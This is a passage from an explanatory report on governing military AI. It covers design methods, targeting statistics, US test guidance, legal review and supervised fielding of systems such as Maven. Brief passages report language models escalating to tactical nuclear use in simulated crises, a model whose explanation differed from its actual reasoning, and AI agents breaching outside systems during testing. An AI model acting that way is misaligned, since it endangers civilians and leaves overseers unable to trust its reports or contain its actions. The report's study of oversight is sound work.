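Devitt's main safeguard is the quality of the planning. In medicine, an advance directive carries more weight if the patient understood the options and talked at length with experts. Similarly, a commander who was given partial information to suit someone else's agenda has not decided freely and cannot bear full moral responsibility for the decision. Investigators should therefore be able to see both the signed document and the experts' advice, including any objections.

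Devitt also considers whether the whole planning team should share responsibility, but concludes that actions in war must be traceable to specific people. A single signature makes that easier, but if the signatory relied on staff or software they did not understand, it may make them a moral crumple zone, blamed for failures they had little control over. Wood warns that decision-support software can lead people to hand over their judgement while still appearing to decide. A commander could do this by signing a directive whose limits were proposed by such software. Before signing, the commander should therefore predict what the system will do in 20 unfamiliar scenarios, and the team should compare these predictions with simulations.

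Devitt expects the first directive for a weapon to take a lot of work, but thinks forces can build a library of reusable documents. Reusing documents saves time, but it also makes it easy to sign a page that nobody has reread. A unit can test for this in an exercise by leaving last month's patrol boundary in a draft and seeing whether the commander notices.

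## Turning the requirements into design, tests and legal review

A requirement has no effect until engineers build it into a product, testers check it and lawyers review the result. For example, a rule against striking targets based on imagery more than 30 days old needs a screen that shows the reviewer each image's date, a trial with outdated images and a lawyer who has seen the results. Designers can begin earlier by asking what matters to the people who will use a system or live near its targets.

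### Value-sensitive design

Value-sensitive design is a method for building such concerns into technology. Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn first developed it for computer systems in the early 1990s. Boshuijzen-van Burken (2023) proposes using it for autonomous weapons and adopts a loose definition of a value as something that a person or group considers important in life. Designers go back and forth between three kinds of investigation:

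- Conceptual: whose values count, and what should happen when they conflict?
- Empirical: what do the people involved care about, and how do they rank competing values?
- Technical: which features of a product support or hinder those values?

Firearm safeties show why it matters whose values designers consider. On an M16, the safety is one position of the lever that selects the type of fire. A Glock pistol has its safety in the trigger, so a shooter can fire without moving a lever first. Both designs help prevent accidental shots, but the Glock's removes a short delay that might have protected the person in front of the gun.

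Friedman and colleagues distinguish people who use a technology from people it affects indirectly, and say that designers often ignore the second group. A European Defence Agency case study on a drone that can attack autonomously includes both groups, listing the operator, teammates and commanding officers as well as civilians around the target.

Each group needs a different approach. Operators can go through a simulated mission and say where they felt uneasy. Lawyers can read the same scenario and mark each point at which they would need another fact. Members of the public rarely know the technology, so researchers have to explain the options and their trade-offs. *Value Sensitive Design meets Participatory Value Evaluation for autonomous systems in Defence* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Spruit and colleagues, 2023) describes an Australian project that began with an anonymous online discussion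 among engineers, lawyers, ethicists and campaigners. They chose two example systems and the values at stake, and a large public survey followed.

Critics object that the method has no ethical commitments of its own. Without them, designers cannot tell a moral value from a preference, and the product may serve a majority while harming a minority. This is a serious problem for weapons, because the civilians most at risk usually live in another country and take no part in the design. A framework can deal with part of this problem by treating the law as a minimum that designers cannot lower on the basis of survey results.

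There is also little evidence about results. Boshuijzen-van Burken notes that most publications describe the conceptual or empirical work but not the technical step. Secrecy makes that step even harder to study in weapons projects.

### How Australians spent a design budget

Survey respondents can say that every value is important. To avoid this, Boshuijzen-van Burken, de Vries and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous military systems beyond human control*, gave 1,980 Australians a limited budget for improving two imaginary systems. The budget covered at most about a quarter of the options.

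The first system was a mine-clearing submarine that detonates mines by itself when its confidence level is 99 percent. Participants could pay for more human control, better sensors, more batteries or more Australian parts. Thirty-one percent left the submarine fully autonomous. Another 61 percent chose the smallest increase in human control, which required permission when the confidence level was below 99 percent. Only 7 percent wanted to require permission every time.

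The second system was a drone that drops bombs and had hit the intended target in 98 percent of cases.

| Feature for the drone | Share who bought it |
| --- | --- |
| Video recordings of bombings | 40% |
| Emergency communication system | 39% |
| Extra battery power | 32% |
| Human-assisted decisions | 28% |
| Geographical restriction | 26% |
| Adapter for spreading seeds | 18% |
| Swarm mode | 10% |

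Participants who bought video recordings often wanted proof of what the drone had hit, to improve the drone or to investigate possible war crimes. The kind of system also affected people's choices. Of those who had wanted no human control over the submarine, 23 percent bought human-assisted decisions for the drone.

Respondents outside the 28 percent did not necessarily oppose human involvement, since they may have preferred to spend the money on something else. The ranking could change with different prices. The survey also covered only the country that would own the drone. Still, it gives designers a good reason to include recordings, which a debate about human control alone might overlook.

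The most popular option for the submarine, asking permission when it is less than 99 percent sure that an object is a mine, depends on that certainty being accurate. If the submarine is often wrong when it is 99 percent sure, asking permission below that level will not prevent many mistakes.

### Designing a human-machine team

The method of van Diggelen and colleagues treats people and machines as a team and repeats three phases: analysis, design and evaluation.

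In the analysis, designers study what the machine can do, who makes decisions, what those people know and how much time they have. They then write scenarios, including ones in which things go wrong, and look for conflicts between values. For instance, a robot that searches a house for a bomb may protect the neighbourhood while intruding on the residents' privacy.

In the design phase, they decide who should handle each of those points. The researchers describe reusable arrangements called team design patterns. Four of them would work as follows for a surveillance drone that might fly low over civilians:

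| Pattern | What happens | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A person takes over | Someone watches the drone and chooses its height when civilians appear | The person must be paying attention |
| A person decides beforehand | The drone takes off with a rule against flying low over civilians | The rule may not suit the situation |
| A person decides twice | Someone sets the rule and makes the final decision during the flight | It needs time and a working link |
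| The machine asks | The drone detects civilians and asks a person what to do | If it misses them, it doesn't ask |

Designers can also restrict the conditions in which a system may operate. The Goalkeeper, a naval gun made by Thales, fires automatically only in open water and only at fast incoming missiles. Van Diggelen and colleagues call the set of conditions in which a system behaves acceptably its moral operational design domain. If no such conditions exist, nobody should use the system.

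The evaluation phase measures whether people felt in control, whether they had the skill, time and information to decide well, and whether they later thought the team had acted ethically.

The researchers tried the method in a project for the Dutch defence ministry. They imagined an explosion in a block of flats in a fictional country with a separatist conflict. One team had to rescue victims while another secretly looked for the attackers. Each team had three soldiers and five unarmed, dog-shaped robots, with abilities the researchers expected such robots to have in about eight years.

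Eight soldiers carried out the mission in virtual reality while walking on a treadmill. Some said that human control was important but should not mean having to approve many of the robot's actions. They also felt less in control when a robot was out of sight and they didn't know what it was doing. The researchers turned these comments into two requirements for the next version, one to limit communication and one to keep soldiers aware of each robot's location and activities.

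A week later the soldiers discussed their values in a workshop. One wanted to always put care before speed. They also noticed practical problems. For example, the camera was only 70 centimetres high, so a robot could miss victims whom a standing person would see. Others pointed out that an unarmed robot could not arrest anyone and might reveal that soldiers were nearby. The researchers suggested requiring robots to stay with people and excluding robots from missions that depend on silence.

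The exercise had the advantage of revealing these problems before anyone built the system. But eight soldiers are a small group, and the workshop included no representatives of the civilians in the flats, although the method recommends involving them. The chapter does not report a test of the improved design.

### From one value to a test

The table shows how one of the soldiers' concerns leads to a test. The concern and the general requirement come from the Dutch project, but the details are invented.

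| Stage | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Value | Human control, which soldiers felt they lost when a robot was out of sight |
| Requirement | A soldier can always say where each robot is, what it is doing and how old that information is |
| Interface feature | A wrist display shows each robot's position and task. After ten seconds without contact, the symbol turns grey and a clock starts |
| Test | Testers blank the display at 100 unexpected moments in a simulated search and question the soldier. At least 90 answers must be right |

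Testers should cut the radio link in some of these trials, since a display that shows an old position as current would be worse than no display. They should also measure how many victims the soldiers find. The feature has failed if soldiers always know where the robots are but overlook victims because they keep checking their wrists.

If an engineer later wants to remove the clock to make room on the screen, a record of this kind shows which requirement depends on it. Large projects need many such records. Lundberg, Andersson and Stirna (2026), in *Enhancing Military Architectural Frameworks with Method Chunks*, point out that NATO's standard framework for describing military systems specifies what designers should model but gives little guidance on how to do it. They add seven reusable sets of steps for linking needs to designs and demonstrate them on a surveillance system, but have not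 yet evaluated the complete method with users.

### Why 95 percent can mean 28 percent

Suppose a supplier reports that its software recognises military vehicles with "95 percent confidence". The figure could be the software's own score for one object or its success rate in a trial. Assume the more useful meaning, that the software flags 95 percent of military vehicles (its sensitivity) and ignores 95 percent of civilian ones (its specificity).

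Whether a particular alarm is right also depends on the base rate, which here is the share of vehicles that are military. If the software scans 10,000 vehicles and 2 percent are military, the results are:

| | Military | Civilian | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 190 | 490 | 680 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,310 | 9,320 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Only 190 of the 680 alarms, about 28 percent, are correct. Civilian vehicles are so common that even a small error rate produces more false alarms than there are military vehicles.

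The US Department of Defense's rules for operational testing, in *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), define three measures that show this. Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, here 95 percent. Recall is the share of military vehicles that the software finds, also 95 percent. Precision is the share of alarms that are right, here 28 percent. Accuracy is the least informative of the three, because a program that called every vehicle civilian would be 98 percent accurate.

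A test can hide the problem if half the vehicles in it are military, because the same software would then have a precision of 95 percent. Testers should therefore use a realistic mix of vehicles or calculate precision for the base rate they expect in the field. If 2 percent of vehicles are military, the software can reach 95 percent precision only if it wrongly flags no more than about one in 1,000 civilian vehicles.

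A second check can greatly improve precision if it uses separate information. If another sensor with the same error rates examines the 680 flagged vehicles, and its errors are independent, it confirms about 180 military and 25 civilian ones. Precision rises to 88 percent, though the two sensors together miss about 20 military vehicles, compared with ten for the first sensor alone. If the second check uses the same image and makes the same mistakes, precision stays at 28 percent.

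Boshuijzen-van Burken notes that thresholds like these make values especially tangible. A stricter threshold spares more civilian vehicles but lets more military ones escape. The choice looks technical, and a programmer may make it unless someone assigns it to a commander who has legal advice.

### How many trials are enough

A system that has never failed in testing may have had few chances to fail. If it completes n independent trials without a failure, the rule of three gives 3/n as the approximate upper limit on its failure rate at 95 percent confidence.

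| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
| --- | --- |
| 30 | About 1 in 10 |
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

The rule works because a system that fails once in 1,000 uses has a 99.9 percent chance of passing any one trial. Its chance of passing 3,000 in a row is 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5 percent. A perfect series would therefore be unlikely if the true failure rate were 1 in 1,000 or higher. If the system fails once, the testers need about 4,750 trials in total to support the same claim.

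At ten live trials a day, 3,000 trials take 300 days. Even then, a failure rate just below 1 in 1,000 could mean nearly one failure a day in a campaign with 1,000 strikes a day. Simulation is much faster, but it only measures how often the system fails in the simulator, so testers need enough live trials to check that simulated and live failure rates agree.

The trials must also represent the conditions in which the system will operate. If testers repeat 30 scenarios 100 times each, they have 3,000 trials but have sampled only 30 situations. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns against this kind of repetition. It estimates that weather, terrain, traffic, enemy behaviour and other factors could easily combine into billions or trillions of conditions. A good sample can support a claim about the average failure rate across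 these conditions, but it can easily miss a rare combination in which the system always fails.

### When good results stop applying

**Changed conditions.** Suppose a weapon passes all 3,000 trials, but only 30 of them involved smoke. A failure rate of about 10 percent in smoke is still plausible. If the weapon is then used in a city where half of its missions involve smoke, its overall failure rate could be about 5 percent, or 50 times the figure in the test report. The guidebook gives the simpler example of a ground vehicle developed for well-marked American roads that has to drive in Britain.

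**Deception.** The rule of three assumes that situations arise more or less at random, but an enemy looks for the ones that cause failures. If a certain paint pattern makes the model mistake a truck for an ambulance, the enemy may paint every truck that way within a month. The Pentagon's manual therefore requires testers to try to fool the model, corrupt its data or extract information from it. Such tests can find weaknesses, but they cannot give a reliable failure rate against an enemy who keeps trying new tricks.

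**Software updates.** Trials of one version are only indirect evidence about the next. A retrained model may get better at recognising tanks but worse at recognising school buses. Systems that learn during use change without a formal update, so the guidebook describes their test results as a snapshot. In its example, a vehicle gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces, which could affect where it drives on different terrain. Learning in the field can also make a system lose what it had learned about rare but important situations.

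Software updates may become more frequent. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that new Pentagon guidance took effect on 8 September 2026. If AI tools let a supplier release a new version every week, a unit cannot repeat 3,000 live trials each time. It can instead run a large automated test on every version and add live trials when the results change or the update affects how the system identifies targets.

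### Current US test guidance

The Pentagon's manual on operational testing took effect in December 2024. It distinguishes four sets of data, and the last is the most important for independent testing:

1. Developers train the model on the first set.
2. They use the second to check its learning and adjust it.
3. Developers and testers share the third to measure the finished model.
4. Testers keep the fourth to themselves. It includes unfamiliar and faulty inputs, and shows how the model handles data that its developers have never seen.

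Testers must also assess whether users can predict the system's actions, notice unexpected behaviour and react in time. After fielding, the programme needs a plan for monitoring changes and criteria for when to test again. Testers also support ways to detect drift (a growing difference between current data and the data used to build the model) and to return to an earlier version.

Two guidebooks cover testing during development. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025) deals with AI in general. The September guidebook on autonomous systems recommends assurance cases, which are structured arguments linking each safety claim to its evidence, and runtime assurance, in which a separate mechanism monitors the system and intervenes if it leaves safe limits. It warns that removing the operator shifts responsibility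 for safety towards designers, developers and testers.

Much of this guidance is good, but it does not cover every system. The September guidebook excludes decision aids that do not physically act, and the manual does not yet apply to generative AI or reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. A drafter can still borrow the use of withheld data and the tests of user understanding for these systems.

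Programmes also do not always follow the guidance they have. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress. Officials told the GAO that AI projects, some of them weapons, did not always closely follow the Pentagon's AI guidelines.

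In separate work on weapons testing, GAO found that policies for the programmes that account for most weapons spending largely lacked leading practices. GAO wants testers to work in repeated rounds alongside development, using digital copies of the system. As of March 2026, the Pentagon planned to revise its policies by the end of the year, according to GAO. Cuts to the test offices, covered in the next section, could make any new policy harder to carry out.

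### Language models as military advisers

The manual's exclusion of generative AI is a practical problem because language models already help produce target lists, as Claude did in Maven. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) also lists a planned Pentagon project, Agent Network, which will develop AI agents for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning through execution".

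Researchers have mostly tested language models in imaginary crises. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen et al., 2025) tested seven models on 400 scenarios written by experts. Some models recommended escalation much more often than others, and many recommended less escalation for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models play the leaders of nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95 percent of the games. One model, GPT-5.2, was restrained when a game had no fixed end but escalated sharply when there was a deadline.

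The nuclear figure is weak evidence of how often a model would recommend a nuclear strike to a real commander. The models were playing leaders in a game, with no people to advise and nothing at stake, and the companies have since released newer models. The effect of the deadline is more useful to a tester, because a model that passed a trial without time pressure could give very different advice under a deadline in a real crisis.

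Rephrasing a question can also change a model's advice, as Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) found in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*. Human advisers disagree with each other too, so a fair test needs a human comparison. In an experiment with 214 national security experts, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) found broad agreement between people and models in a fictional US-China crisis, but significant differences in individual actions.

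A unit could test a language-model adviser by writing ten versions of each of 50 planning problems. The advice should stay the same when only the wording or the countries' names change, but it should change when a version adds a relevant fact, such as a hospital beside the target. Staff officers would answer a sample of the same problems for comparison. The unit should also check whether officers notice bad recommendations, since people often follow wrong advice.

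### Decisions across the life cycle

Before an officer sees a recommendation, other people have chosen the training data, alarm threshold and screen layout. *A Framework for Human Decision-Making* (2024) covers such decisions over the whole life of autonomous and intelligent systems in defence. This white paper from IEEE, a professional organisation for engineers that also writes technical standards, is meant to help people identify the technical questions behind legal requirements, inform ethical discussion and work out which humans are responsible at each stage.

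Assaad and Hepworth (2025) make a similar argument with the example of an aircraft, which cannot operate without designers, manufacturers, regulators and maintenance crews as well as pilots. Another tool, *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021), lists categories and causes of risk to consider before handing a decision to a machine. It is meant to help engineers turn ethics policies into technical requirements.

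A life-cycle approach adds design decisions to the decision map. If software uses a threshold that produces 490 false alarms, the map should show who chose it, what they knew about the base rate and who can change it. An investigator can then examine the choice of threshold as well as the operator's decision to accept one of those alarms.

The white paper is guidance and is not binding. A framework can still require a named person for each design decision, as it does for each human check. It can also require a named person who can stop the project if the decisions do not fit together.

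### A legal review step by step

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a legal review when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare. It does not prescribe a procedure or require the state to publish the result. The ICRC's *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons, Means and Methods of Warfare* (2006) recommends starting the review as early as possible and involving technical, medical and environmental experts as well as lawyers.

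For an autonomous weapon, a thorough review can follow these steps:

1. **Describe the item and its intended use.** The lawyer needs to know what the weapon detects, what makes it fire, what people do and where they will use it. The label matters less. As Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, points out, people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.
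2. **Check for specific bans.** These include treaties that the state has joined, such as the protocol on blinding lasers, and customary law. Technical specifications usually provide the evidence.
3. **Apply the general prohibitions.** A weapon must not cause unnecessary suffering or widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment. It is also unlawful if users cannot direct it at a specific military objective or limit its effects as the law requires. This step needs data on injuries, accuracy and the area affected.
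4. **Ask whether people can use it lawfully in the expected conditions.** The lawyer needs error rates for each setting, results from trials with trained operators and the time it takes to stop an attack. A single accuracy figure is not enough.
5. **Consider the Martens clause.** This old treaty provision protects civilians through "the principles of humanity" and the dictates of public conscience where no specific rule exists. Lawyers disagree about whether it can make a weapon unlawful by itself.
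6. **Decide and record the reasons.** The reviewer can approve the weapon, approve it with limits, ask for more evidence or reject it. Any limits must go into the operating instructions and training.

Suppose a drone that searches for and attacks tanks has the error rates in the vehicle example. In a desert area where nearly all vehicles are military, most of its alarms would be right, and a reviewer might approve it with strict limits on place and time. On farmland where 2 percent of vehicles are military, 72 percent of its alarms would be wrong, so the reviewer should reject that use unless something else reliably prevents attacks on civilian vehicles.

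Public opinion is only weak evidence for the fifth step. Opponents of autonomous weapons cite statements by scientists, faith leaders and civil society groups. But in the Australian survey, 54 percent supported developing technology that can detect and strike targets by itself, and 33 percent opposed it or would accept it only if it outperformed people. A survey of one country cannot establish what the public conscience requires, especially since the question did not mention civilian casualties.

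Approval shows only that lawful use is possible within certain limits. The commander must still judge each attack.

### When an update needs a new review

The ICRC's guide says that states should also review existing weapons after modifications that alter their function. For software, it is hard to decide which changes meet that criterion. A security patch may have no effect on targeting, while a small change to the alarm threshold can double the number of civilian vehicles that a weapon attacks.

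The legal reviewer can list the facts on which the approval depends, such as "wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 1,000 civilian vehicles in the desert" or "an operator can stop an attack within five seconds". Engineers then test every update against the list. If an update fails any item, the weapon stays on the old version until the legal reviewer has assessed the change.

Some changes should trigger a new review even if the test results look good:

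- a new type of target
- a new sensor or a retrained model for identifying targets
- a new kind of place, such as a city instead of a desert
- less human checking, or less time for it
- permission for the system to keep learning during use

Crews can put a weapon to a new use without modifying it. The September guidebook describes how crews later found a way to use the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb developed for fixed targets such as buildings, against moving vehicles. A similar change in how an autonomous weapon is used could put it in situations that neither the testers nor the lawyer considered.

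### Whether decision support needs a review

Lawyers disagree about whether Article 36 covers software that only advises, and national definitions do not settle the question. Australia defines a weapon as a device, "whether tangible or intangible", designed or intended for use in warfare to injure or kill people or to damage objects. "Intangible" can include software, and Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues count even a minesweeping submarine as a weapon in this broad sense. But a program that ranks targets does not damage anything itself, so whether it counts as a weapon depends on how directly harm must follow from its use.

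Supporters of a review rely on the words "means or method of warfare", which are broader than "weapon". They argue that software a force uses to decide what to attack is part of its method. Klonowska (2022), in *Article 36: Review of AI Decision-Support Systems and Other Emerging Technologies of Warfare*, argues for including such systems. Supporters can also point out that a program may contain an unlawful rule. A program that treats every adult man in a district as a fighter, for example, conflicts with the duty of distinction before anyone sees a recommendation.

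Opponents reply that this reading has no clear limit, since maps, radios and spreadsheets also help forces decide what to attack. A person still makes the decision, and the law already requires that person to verify the target. Reviewing every planning tool would take lawyers away from weapons that can kill without further human action.

Trials can show which software deserves review, though they cannot settle what the treaty means. If officers accept nearly all of a program's recommendations, including planted errors, the program has far more influence on who dies than a map does. A ministry can require a review of such programs as policy before lawyers agree on the treaty. The reviewer would ask what criteria the program uses to propose a target, what share of its alarms would be correct at the real base rate, and whether officers can see the source and age of its data.

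## Adopting the system and supervising its use

When a lawyer approves a weapon only for certain conditions, such as use in the desert, other people have to keep to those limits for years. Adoption covers how a force starts using a system, expands its use and stops using it when something goes wrong. Any part of this procedure can turn into paperwork without protecting anyone, so each part needs a record that people can use to tell whether that part is still working.

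| Part of the procedure | Record that shows it works | How it becomes a formality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conditions for fielding | Evidence for each condition, and some decisions to delay or refuse | Officials waive conditions as urgent or mark them "to follow" |
| Staged release | Results from each stage, including stages that overran | Managers set the date of the next stage before the results arrive |
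| Training | Each person's scores on right and wrong recommendations | The unit counts completed courses |
| Logging | An outsider can rebuild randomly chosen decisions from the logs | Reviewers paste the same reason into every entry |
| Incident reporting | Near misses that junior staff reported, and the changes that followed | Reports stop, and commanders take that as a sign of safety |
| Suspension | Dates when use stopped, and what changed before it resumed | Commanders raise the threshold whenever the system gets close to it |

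### Conditions for fielding and staged release

The official who approves fielding should not be the one responsible for delivering the system on schedule. Before signing, that official needs evidence that:

1. lawyers have approved this use, and their limits are in the operating instructions
2. testers have examined this version of the software
3. the unit has enough competent reviewers for the expected number of cases
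4. the unit can still do the work if the system is off
5. the logs work, and investigators outside the unit can read them

The fourth condition is easy to neglect, but a commander who cannot work without a system will not suspend it.

Releasing a system in stages makes sense because good results in one setting may not carry over to another. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) accepts that the case for military autonomy is serious, but raises concerns about proposals to extend autonomous targeting from tightly constrained air defence to ground operations and cities.

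For targeting software, the stages could be:

| Stage | What the software may do | What the unit needs before moving on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shadow | Process real data while staff decide without seeing its output | A review of every disagreement and a sample of the agreements |
| Limited | Recommend fixed military sites in one region, with a full check of each | Reviewers catch enough planted errors, even in busy weeks |
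| Wider | Cover one more region or type of target at a time | The same results after each addition |
| Routine | Work within all the approved limits for a year | A new decision to renew, without which use ends |

Checking a sample of agreements in the shadow stage matters because staff and software may both rely on the same outdated record. If they disagree about 60 of 1,000 targets, analysts could use fresh imagery to check those 60 and another 60 on which staff and software agree. Adding one region or target type at a time lets the unit see which addition caused a rise in errors.

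Commanders may have good reasons to skip a stage during a war. The official should then record what they skipped and set an end date for the exemption, preferably within weeks.

### Training operators and commanders

Operators need practice with the system's typical mistakes. Commanders also need to practise limiting its use, even when this delays an operation. An exercise could give a commander three reports of wrong recommendations from one region and see whether they pause the software there, ask for more information or carry on.

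Training also has to address the shortcuts people take. *Integrators at war* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2026) cites a 2003 study of a US military planning tool whose users kept asking for one simple way to enter information and avoided the richer, more complex method the tool offered. Trainers should watch how people use a system after a month, since they may have stopped using the features the course taught.

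Access can grow much faster than training. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026) told a House subcommittee in May that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial AI models, had over 1.2 million users and that more than 30,000 people had been trained, equal to about 2.5 percent of users. Most of these users probably do office work, and some may have had training elsewhere, so the figure does not describe the people who review targets. But the platform also hosts AI agents that give real-time guidance on the law of armed conflict, and anyone who relies on one needs to know when to stop and call a lawyer.

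### Logs and incident reports

Investigators sometimes cannot tell whether AI played any part in a strike. The Pentagon said it could not tell in the case of reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*. A log should therefore track each target from the first program that handled it, recording the software version, the source and date of the data, what the screen showed and what each person did. It should also record targets that the software dropped or ranked low, because an investigator may need to know why a more suitable target never reached the commander.

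A language model's explanation of its own advice is a poor substitute for these records. Müller and colleagues cite cases in which a model's explanation differed from the reasoning it had used. They suggest logging all of the model's inputs and outputs.

Incident reports should include near misses, such as a wrong target that a reviewer removed an hour before launch. A rise in reports after a system enters service can be a good sign, because it may mean people are noticing problems and feel able to mention them. Rank discourages people from reporting problems, and Müller and colleagues warn of "employee silence" among technical staff who have much less power than the users they serve. A unit can check for silence by planting an obvious fault and counting how many people report it.

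Suppliers should report problems too. In September 2026, AI companies disclosed new incidents in which their agents had breached outside systems during testing (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Suppliers should tell any force that uses a related model about such behaviour before it appears in the press.

### Thresholds that suspend use

After some events, the unit should immediately stop the affected use of the system. If a strike hits a school, for example, the unit should pause all targets that came from the same data or the same version of the software until someone has checked them. Other problems only show up as a rising error rate, so the unit needs to decide in advance what error rate will make it stop.

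Suppose a unit accepts that reviewers miss 10 percent of planted errors. Testers plant 20 a week, so reviewers should miss about two. The unit must decide how many misses in a week should suspend use:

| Suspend after | Chance of suspension if reviewers still miss 10% | Chance of suspension if they now miss 30% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 or more misses | 32% | 96% |
| 5 or more misses | 4% | 76% |

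With a threshold of three, the unit would stop needlessly about one week in three, and commanders would soon ignore the rule. With a threshold of five, it would stop needlessly about twice a year. It would miss a real decline about one week in four, but the chance of missing it two weeks in a row is 6 percent. These figures assume that the errors are equally hard to spot and that reviewers miss them independently.

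A suspension can be partial. Turning off a ship's missile defence could lead to the loss of the ship, so the right response to a fault may be to narrow the target profile or go back to an earlier version. Someone other than the commander waiting to use the system should lift the suspension and record what has changed. Citing "operational need" is not enough, because it gives no reason to think the system works.

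### People who connect developers and users

Müller and colleagues use the term "integrators" for the people responsible for making sure that developers know how a unit works and that the unit knows what the software cannot do. Integrators include project managers, engineers, lawyers and specialists in human behaviour, and their work runs from the first specification to emergency shutdown. Müller and colleagues argue that research and policy concentrate on developers and users and mostly overlook integrators.

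One example is the Signal chat in which senior US officials discussed an upcoming attack in Yemen. A journalist was included by mistake because a phone had stored the wrong number after an automatic contact suggestion. The encryption worked, but nobody had checked whether an ordinary phone and a public app were suitable for the task.

Their paper is about decisions to go to war, which they say differ from decisions within a war. Each decision to go to war usually involves a new enemy, and the few earlier cases available to train a model may not fit. Nobody can know, either, what would have happened if a government had decided differently. By contrast, they describe military decision processes during a war as well understood and well rehearsed.

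Some of the argument is therefore weaker on the battlefield. Investigators can find out whether a building was a school, so they can identify many of the software's errors. With many users, researchers can also compare different screens or training courses, which is hard when the only users are a president and a few advisers. Some safeguards that Müller and colleagues suggest, such as several independent human checks before an attack, would take too long against an incoming missile.

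The case for an integrator, someone who connects users and developers, applies almost completely here. Some Maven users reportedly expected the software to flag outdated records, while Palantir said that this was not its job. An integrator could have asked both groups before the war whether the software would flag these records, and put the answer on the screen. The advice on documentation, logging and shutdown also applies, as does the warning that powerful users will bypass a safeguard they find too complicated.

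Stanley says that Maven's breakthrough came when engineers worked alongside military users and built tools around how those users made decisions, which is some evidence for working this way. But an engineer whose success depends on more people using the product has a reason to play down its faults. Integrators should therefore be able to report a problem to the official who approves fielding, without going through the supplier or the unit's commander.

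Müller and colleagues set out ten areas for integrators to work through and illustrate them with an imaginary government that adopts a commercial language model. The example shows what integrators might do, but not how much they help. A force could measure this by giving integrators to half the units that receive a new system and comparing how many planted errors each group catches.

### The "AI-first" policy and the spread of Maven

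The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 is part of what it calls an AI-first agenda. In April Hegseth told senators that the United States had to "stay ahead" and that AI helps with targeting and many other tasks, according to Lee (2026), in *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI*. Stanley gives several more specific reasons:

- Analysts used to watch drone video for up to 16 hours a day, and tired people miss things.
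- Older procurement programmes often delivered tools that were obsolete on arrival.
- Enemies can attack with cheap drones, so firing an expensive missile at each one is a losing strategy.
- China has invested an estimated $150 billion to $300 billion in the energy and computing infrastructure behind AI.

These are good reasons to adopt useful software quickly. Faster analysis can also protect civilians if staff use the time saved for better checks. Admiral Cooper said during the war that AI tools had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds and that humans would always make the final decision (Chatham House, *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare*, 2026).

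But the pace of Maven's adoption works against staged release. Stanley said Maven had over 50,000 users and had helped US forces strike more than 13,000 targets. He also reported a fourfold increase in users. If that refers to Maven since the war began, about three-quarters of its users had less than three months' experience with it by mid-May. The Pentagon is making Maven a department-wide programme with long-term funding, and Stanley said the question was now how to extend it to more than three million users, and no longer "whether it works".

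Stanley's evidence that the system works is about speed and volume. His statement gives no error rates and does not mention Minab, although the hearing took place more than two months after the strike. Just Security reports that 1,000 targets in a day was ten times what US forces could process before Maven. That increase is impressive if the checks kept up with the volume. A committee considering the next expansion should ask what share of deliberately planted errors reviewers caught at the old pace and at the new one.

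Legislators have had trouble getting even basic information. NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used* reports that the committee's leaders did not know how the military was using AI in Iran. One member, Rob Wittman, was still confident that a human was in the loop.

Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, argues that Western forces cannot keep their present form of oversight at machine speed and should redesign it. He starts from British targeting doctrine, in which a legal adviser says whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser says whether it would be wise. A lawful strike can still split a coalition or turn a community against the force that needs its help. Summers wants allies to agree which judgements stay with people before these systems are fully in place. That sequence is sensible because taking a task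 back from software is much harder once the staff who used to do it have gone.

### Fewer testers and civilian-harm staff

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to cut its staff by about half, to 46 people (30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader). Hegseth wrote in his memorandum that a review had found redundant work that slowed the delivery of weapons. The order reduced the staff who check whether operational tests are adequate and report to Congress, but it did not halve the number of tests, because the armed services carry out most of them themselves. The cut came as AI was making these tests harder to design.

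The size of the cuts to civilian-harm work is less clear. Amnesty International USA's *Four Months After Horrific Minab School Airstrike, Accountability Delayed* (2026) says that the administration "slashed" these programmes in 2025, but gives no staff numbers. Any percentage is hard to interpret without knowing whether it counts filled or planned posts, and whether the work moved to another office. Hegseth's reasons are on record in Common Dreams, which reports that he favours "maximum lethality" and has complained of "stupid rules of engagement".

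Even a commander who believes that some rules are too strict needs to know whom a strike killed. Otherwise nobody can tell whether looser rules or new software have led to more deaths. Suppose 1 percent of 13,000 strikes lead to a credible report of civilian harm, and each of those 130 cases takes 80 hours to examine. Five analysts working 40 hours a week would need a year to examine them all. These rates are invented, but a ministry can substitute its own before deciding how many analysts to keep.

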